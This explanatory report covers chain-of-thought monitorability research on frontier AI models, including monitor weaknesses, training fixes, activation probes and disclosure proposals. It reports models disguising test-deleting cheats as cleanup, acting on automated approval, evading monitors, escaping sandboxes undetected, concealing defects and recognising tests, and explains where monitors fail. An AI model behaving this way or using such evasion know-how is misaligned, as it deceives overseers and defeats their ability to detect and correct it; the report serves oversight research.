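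Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, which often omitted or weakened the evidence a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap largely closed in several tests. Astra scored lower in almost every test at a medium reasoning setting, where it writes much less than its predecessor. OpenAI thinks Astra has less need and less tendency to write down its reasoning, which fits both halves of the original argument.

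In a few tests, the problem was the content of the reasoning. One set of health questions appears to measure whether a patient's opinion sways the model's answer. Astra's answers shifted, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent medical rationale, even in long chains of thought. Its final answers acknowledged the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so they would have been more useful to a monitor than the reasoning. When Astra cheated on impossible coding tasks, it tended to describe the workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a way around the restriction. OpenAI doesn't regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment, but a monitor that relies on incriminating words will miss the workaround whether or not the concealment was deliberate.

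Some of the differences in score came from the monitor's errors. In one test, the monitor and the program that graded its judgements classified different file operations as needing the user's consent. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol's honest work looked suspicious because the model had tried some dubious shortcuts and then removed them. Such errors make small differences in score between models hard to interpret.

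When misconduct is rare, even a very accurate monitor can raise far more false alarms than true ones. In the simulation of staff coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's 54,218 runs for serious misconduct. If that is roughly the true number, a monitor that correctly cleared 99% of innocent runs would still raise about 540 false alarms. Korbak and colleagues point out that false alarms may be tolerable when the agent can easily try again, though they are much less so if every alarm wakes a member of the security team.

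Monitoring a model's actions can make up for some of what its reasoning leaves out. OpenAI says that highly destructive acts are usually incriminating enough to catch without a chain of thought. Actions reveal much less about intentions. A model that does badly on a safety test behaves the same way whether it lacks the ability or is holding back on purpose. In AISI's simulated cyber tests, Astra often asked the user for permission before it acted, and sometimes went ahead after only an automated message. From the actions alone, this could look like an honest misunderstanding, but in some cases Astra's chain of thought showed that it knew the message was automated.

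AISI's December study suggests that monitoring actions is also becoming less reliable. When researchers asked models to break out of a simulated isolated environment with weak protections, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. A newer model, which AISI doesn't identify, escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex operations, perhaps because a longer series of actions leaves more evidence.

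This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that Astra's actions have become more transparent. The models were different. AISI also told its models to evade detection or at least to attempt something forbidden, whereas OpenAI's comparison covers mostly ordinary behaviour.

### How much the adversarial tests show

When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and in some tests when it only mentioned a monitor, Astra went undetected more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says its findings come largely from such adversarial tests. It says it released Astra because the model stayed within security and safety limits more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in its alignment tests. There is little evidence that models conceal their reasoning without being told to. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* repeats a claim from unnamed sources, first reported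 by Axios, that some unreleased models show signs of doing so, but it gives no measurements.

The caveat is fair, but it doesn't cover the drop OpenAI measured in what Astra's ordinary reasoning reveals, because Astra wasn't told to hide anything. An overseer therefore loses some information even if Astra never tries to deceive anyone.

The evidence that Astra behaves better also comes partly from monitors. In the simulation of staff coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs for serious misconduct and 34 of Astra's. If monitors catch less of what Astra does, some of that difference could be misconduct they missed. To explain all of it, the monitor's catch rate would have to be much lower for Astra. If it caught 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's violations and both models committed equally many, it would have caught only 42% of Astra's. Better conduct is the more likely explanation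 for most of the difference, but counting flags can't separate the two possibilities.

A model may also behave well because it realises it is being tested, which researchers usually detect by reading its reasoning. OpenAI found written signs of such awareness in 9.6% of Astra's simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. After excluding every task where either model showed these signs, OpenAI still found about 57% fewer flags for serious misconduct for Astra than for Sol. This check misses any awareness that a model doesn't write down, so it becomes less reliable as chains of thought get shorter. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found written awareness in 41.1% of its Astra samples at a high reasoning setting. Because of this, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence about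 Astra's alignment either way.

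## Ways to keep planning readable, or to read it elsewhere

A monitor learns less from Astra's chain of thought than from its predecessor's, mostly because Astra writes less. A developer can change what training rewards, deploy models that write more, or look for the missing information in activations. Outsiders can't judge these choices unless they know how much a model reasons without text, so researchers have also proposed disclosure rules.

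### Training pressure on the chain of thought

Penalising a model when its chain of thought mentions cheating can teach it to cheat without mentioning it. Suppose the billing agent trains on tasks where an honest fix passes the tests 20% of the time, while deleting the failing test always works. It earns one point when the tests pass and loses one when a monitor finds cheating in its reasoning. An honest attempt then earns 0.2 points on average, open cheating earns nothing, and cheating without mentioning it earns a full point. Training strengthens whatever earns most, so the agent keeps cheating and stops writing about it. Deleting a test takes no plan, and the penalty might work better on cheating that the agent had to plan in writing.

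In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI reported that penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and made models hide their intent. It advised developers not to put strong optimisation pressure on chains of thought. A company that wants to show users a presentable version can have a separate model summarise the original.

Training can still put pressure on the chain of thought when only the outputs are graded. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* examines this kind of training, with a monitor as the grader. A habit of sounding safe can spread from outputs to reasoning, as Korbak and colleagues feared. The output also depends on the reasoning before it, so if harmless-looking reasoning makes a harmless-looking output more likely, training reinforces both. The paper offers a remedy for each effect, and the two remedies together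 gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

When a training sample sets off one of its monitors, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in training. An agent can therefore earn full reward for cheating that OpenAI has detected, which the company accepts to avoid teaching the agent to hide its cheating. The monitors still put some pressure on training because, according to *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI tracks their flags during reinforcement learning and uses them in deciding whether to continue or modify training. This is close to the slow, indirect selection that Korbak and colleagues warned about.

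Reinforcement learning can also make a chain of thought easier to monitor even when developers aren't training for that. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds this effect in training on problems with checkable answers, and links it to models giving a narrower range of responses. The gains were negligible when the training problems were too hard, and allowing longer contexts in training may reduce them even as performance improves. Developers of long-running agents can hardly avoid long contexts, so they probably can't rely on this effect.

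### Rewarding text that predicts the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, propose rewarding a chain of thought for being informative. The quantity they want to increase is the conditional mutual information I(O; Z | X), where X is the prompt, Z the chain of thought and O the output. It measures how much reading Z reduces the uncertainty about O for someone who already has the prompt. To estimate it, they sample n attempts at the same prompt and calculate for attempt i

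rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [ ln π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln( (1/n) × Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ]

Here π is the probability the model gives to an output, |oᵢ| is the length of the output, and the sum runs over the chains of thought from all n attempts.

Suppose the billing agent makes four attempts, and one of them ends with an edit to the shared rounding function. That edit has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three. The average is 0.3, so the bracket is ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the reasoning had been so general that the edit was equally likely after all four chains of thought, the bracket would have been zero.

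The calculation needs no examples of misconduct and no monitor, so training gives the model no particular monitor to outwit. But a high score doesn't guarantee that a monitor will learn anything useful. Let Y be the property an overseer cares about, such as whether a program cheats. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the chain of thought can raise the best possible monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 × I(Y; Z | X)) over reading the prompt alone. They also show that

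I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

Training could therefore raise the total by adding details about the output that are unrelated to cheating. The information could also be in a form that only the model can decode.

In their later paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) address the danger of a private code by limiting how far training can change which outputs follow a given chain of thought. For example, if "round once, at the end" used to lead to a rounding fix, the model is penalized if the same words start leading to a deleted test. They also cap the reward within each group of attempts, so the most informative quarter get no reward for improving further and training concentrates on the rest.

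The calculation pairs each output with reasoning from other attempts, so it measures whether the text influences the output, much as Zaman and Srivastava's indirect effect does. It has the same limit, because a model that chose its edit in its activations and then described it in its reasoning would score well. An overseer might accept that if the description was complete.

The reward also misses any influence that all attempts share, because it depends only on differences between them. If a professor's hint sways every attempt in the same way, mentioning the hint doesn't make any output more predictable, so it adds no reward.

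### Repairing three damaged models

Anwar and colleagues tested this training on three models whose chains of thought had become less informative. The first was GPT-OSS-120B, which they had trained to write shorter reasoning. A separate model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for completeness and for legibility, and the monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings. On GPQA-Diamond, 200 steps of training for shorter reasoning lowered the score from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of that loss while preserving 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered 42% of the loss on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of knowledge questions, and 24% on AIME, a mathematics competition.

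These changes are small on a four-point scale, about 0.18 points for GPQA-Diamond. The paper's summary that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability overstates the results for this model, especially on AIME, where written reasoning probably matters most.

The other two models had learned to conceal misconduct. One was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that the researchers had trained to pass two visible tests of its code while evading a monitor. When it succeeded, its code usually failed a hidden third test. The other was GPT-OSS-120B, trained on documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers and then described a monitor and the threat of a shutdown. The table shows the results before the new training, after training with the reward alone, and after training with both the reward and the limit on changed meanings.

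| Measure | Before | Reward alone | Reward with limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Programs that are correct | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Cheating programs the monitor catches | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| False alarms on other programs | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |
| Replies that deny a real defect | 55.6% | 0.0% | 24.5% |
| Denials the monitor catches | 39.5% | none to catch | 93.1% |

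With the limit, the share of programs with unnoticed cheating fell from about 85% to 17%, and the share of replies with an unnoticed denial fell from about 34% to 2%. The reward alone reduced misconduct further. However, most of the resulting programs had no cheating but didn't work, and the results varied widely between training runs.

To see what had changed in the coding model, the researchers had one version write code from another version's chains of thought. Most of the improvement came from new reasoning that the old version could also have turned into correct code, so the written text largely determined the program in this small model.

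The evidence that the method moves reasoning into the text is weaker for undamaged models. The researchers looked for passages that changed the probability of the model's own final answer by more than ten percentage points. In the original GPT-OSS-120B, the share of chains of thought with at least one such passage rose from 41.9% to 45.5% on GPQA-Diamond, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely and the average chain grew from 71 to 115 sentences. Controllability on that benchmark didn't rise meaningfully once they allowed for length. It's unknown whether the gains would last through further training or renewed pressure to evade a monitor, or whether they would appear in stronger agents whose reasoning has become less informative on its own.

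### Smaller models that write more

A developer can also choose a smaller model, which has to write out more of its reasoning. Smaller models usually have fewer layers, so they can do less computation per token. To measure the tradeoff between model size and reasoning length, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned two orders of magnitude, then gave each the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding. It ran every model at many levels of reasoning effort and compared monitorability at settings where the models had equal average scores on three capability benchmarks.

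In general, a smaller model at higher reasoning effort could match the capability of a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both the additional computation this requires and the small loss of capability compared with spending that computation on longer reasoning by the larger model.

The computation needed for an answer is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If a model with 100 billion parameters solves a problem in 1,000 tokens and one with 10 billion needs 20,000, the smaller model uses twice the computation. It also has to run 20 times as many forward passes in sequence, so the user may wait much longer. OpenAI's comparison leaves out this delay.

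OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so the trade may differ on unfamiliar work. More fundamentally, the smaller model replaces a larger one running at low effort. When a task needs the largest model at full effort, there may be no smaller model that can do it.

Developers can also give the monitor more computation. OpenAI found that monitors improve when they reason for longer, and that they improve faster when they can see the chain of thought than when they see only actions. The follow-up questions described earlier take even less computation, because an overseer can save them for suspicious cases.

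*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes training a model to cut its forward passes short when the next token is easy to predict. This would limit hidden computation on the tokens where the model has the most to spare, which it could use for something unrelated to the words. The model should write more as a result, though the paper presents this as an expectation, not a finding.

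### Disclosing what an architecture permits

If a company makes any of these trades privately, outsiders can't tell. Redwood Research proposed in September 2026 that companies regularly report the opaque serial depth of their near-frontier models, meaning the longest computation each can run without passing through readable text. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. They would include research prototypes, partly because an architecture is easiest to abandon at that stage. An outside organisation would verify the figures. It could do so without seeing the designs by interviewing employees, who would also have a way to report false statements to it.

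Depth indicates what an architecture makes possible, which may differ from what a model has learned to do. Redwood therefore suggests comparing no-CoT capability with overall capability, either alongside depth or in place of it, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. For example, past models might have gained 6 points without written reasoning for every 10 points they gained overall. If a new architecture then added 10 points overall and 15 without written reasoning, it would have made written reasoning less necessary, even if its depth were modest. This comparison could also reveal the effect of better pretraining, which depth doesn't measure.

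Companies would also publish a policy explaining which architectures they think could allow much more hidden reasoning, what test results would make such an architecture acceptable, and how they weigh performance against monitorability. They would disclose roughly how much of their research goes into these designs. About every six months, outside experts would review the evidence and run their own tests. In some tests, a model would try to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Redwood recommends fine-tuning the model for this, since a model that was only prompted might fail on purpose.

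Redwood acknowledges that depth doesn't fully measure hidden communication, because agents could exchange parts of their KV caches with little increase in depth. The capabilities index doesn't specifically measure the most worrying abilities, such as subverting oversight. Companies would also have to reveal some intellectual property, which Redwood thinks the public interest justifies. Irving's objection applies here too, since verifying a depth of a few hundred layers could rule out a sudden jump without showing that the model is safe.

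OpenAI has since published some evidence of this kind, though it comes from the company's own assessments. Its November study examined how architecture and other factors affect what models can do without a chain of thought. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

Taylor and colleagues identify five sources of information for overseers: a model's behaviour, its chains of thought, its activations, the design of its memory, and training for honesty. They expect current oversight to erode without effective intervention, and advise developers to report changes more broadly and invest in newer techniques as fallbacks.

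### Reading activations instead

Developers have taken activation monitoring further than any other fallback. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a monitoring system whose first layer is activation probes. If a probe flags an agent, a model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. Suspicious cases go to an investigating agent that can read the whole history. In sensitive settings, the system also runs an automated check against network records before it alerts a person.

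OpenAI tuned the probes to miss as little as possible, even if that means false alarms. It is still studying whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. OpenAI doesn't rely on the probes to screen some of its most sensitive work. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic go directly to the reviewing model, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

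When OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In September, the monitors took 15 minutes to detect a model that had reached the internet during training. Neither case shows how much the probes contributed, and if frontier training was already not using them in September, they played no part in the second. OpenAI gives no detection rates. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, tested the version of the system that preceded the expansion and found gaps that left some agent activity unreviewed. OpenAI says it has fixed most of them.

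False alarms also limit how the company can use the results. Only alerts from frontier training can reach staff at any hour. Alerts from most other internal activity reach them during working hours, and those for internal Codex traffic are switched off.

Other developers have mostly used probes to screen for misuse by people, not for misconduct by an agent itself. The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes two such systems, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in which a language model checks what the probes flag. Anthropic's system did well against testers seeking help with weapons of mass destruction. Google DeepMind tried to detect cyberattacks, a harder case, and known attacks still got past every method it tried more than 1% of the time.

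*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (earning reward through an unintended loophole) and presents probes that detect it in real time. If the result holds up outside the company, such probes would help catch cheating that takes too little thought to leave a trace in the text. However, detecting that an agent is cheating now reveals much less than reading what it intends to do next would.

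According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, Anthropic built a system in which one part describes an activation in English and a second part tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards both parts for an accurate reconstruction. In a staged blackmail test, Claude Opus 4.6 never wrote that the situation might be artificial, but the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In ten of 16 evaluations, the method found signs of test awareness in more than 5% of cases. The model's written text showed such awareness in almost no cases in most of the evaluations.

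This reveals something a reader of the chain of thought would have missed. But an accurate reconstruction doesn't prove the English is true, because the two parts could come to use words in ways a reader wouldn't expect. Anwar and colleagues faced the same risk of a private code. To check a description, researchers would have to change the activation it refers to and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly, as Gurnee and colleagues did with single words.

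Text and activation monitoring can improve together. On three safety benchmarks, Anwar and colleagues' training made unsafe replies easier to predict from either source. On HarmBench, the better of their two text monitors improved from 63.8% to 74.6% in balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%, and a simple probe of the activations improved from 71.4% to 80.2%. The probe's higher score shows that the activations still held information the text monitor didn't get. These were 7-billion-parameter models answering harmful requests, and predicting unsafe replies is a very different task from reading an agent's plan. Developers would also have to keep probes out of the reward, because a model rewarded for its probe scores might learn to evade the probe, just as it can learn to evade a text monitor.

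### Industry norms and safety cases

Whether companies accept the costs of these measures depends partly on what they have agreed to. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), published in January by an association of AI developers, recommends four norms:

- Develop and publish evaluations of monitorability, and report the results for each model where appropriate.
- All else equal, don't train chains of thought to "look nice".
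- All else equal, prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long serial reasoning, until interpretability methods offer similar insight.
- Use monitorability scores in decisions about algorithms, data and architectures.

The Forum doesn't recommend making raw chains of thought public, since that would give companies a reason to clean them up. It accepts that other considerations may override its advice. For example, rewarding correct individual steps might make a model safer overall even if it made the text less informative. Because the advice holds only "all else equal", a company can follow the third norm and still reuse layers if it judges that the gain in performance outweighs the loss of readability, and the Forum sets no limit on that loss.

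OpenAI's September proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, a comprehensive argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls that standard an "aspirational north star", because AI systems gain new abilities at each level of capability, which makes them hard to analyse so rigorously. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

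A safety case could make the Forum's norms more demanding. If a developer claimed that an agent can't plan an escape without writing the plan down, it would have to support this with tests of what the agent can do without writing. If the tests didn't support the claim, the developer would have to rely on something else, such as containment. OpenAI already relies heavily on containment during research, and now believes that frontier training should have no live internet access. By November, it had introduced a safety-case process and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage. It says its new requirements slow its releases.

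The review still has to settle how much loss of monitorability is too much. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra that month even though the model evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, according to a passage from its system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Redwood's proposal would let outside experts see the unredacted test results and have them publish their own conclusions.
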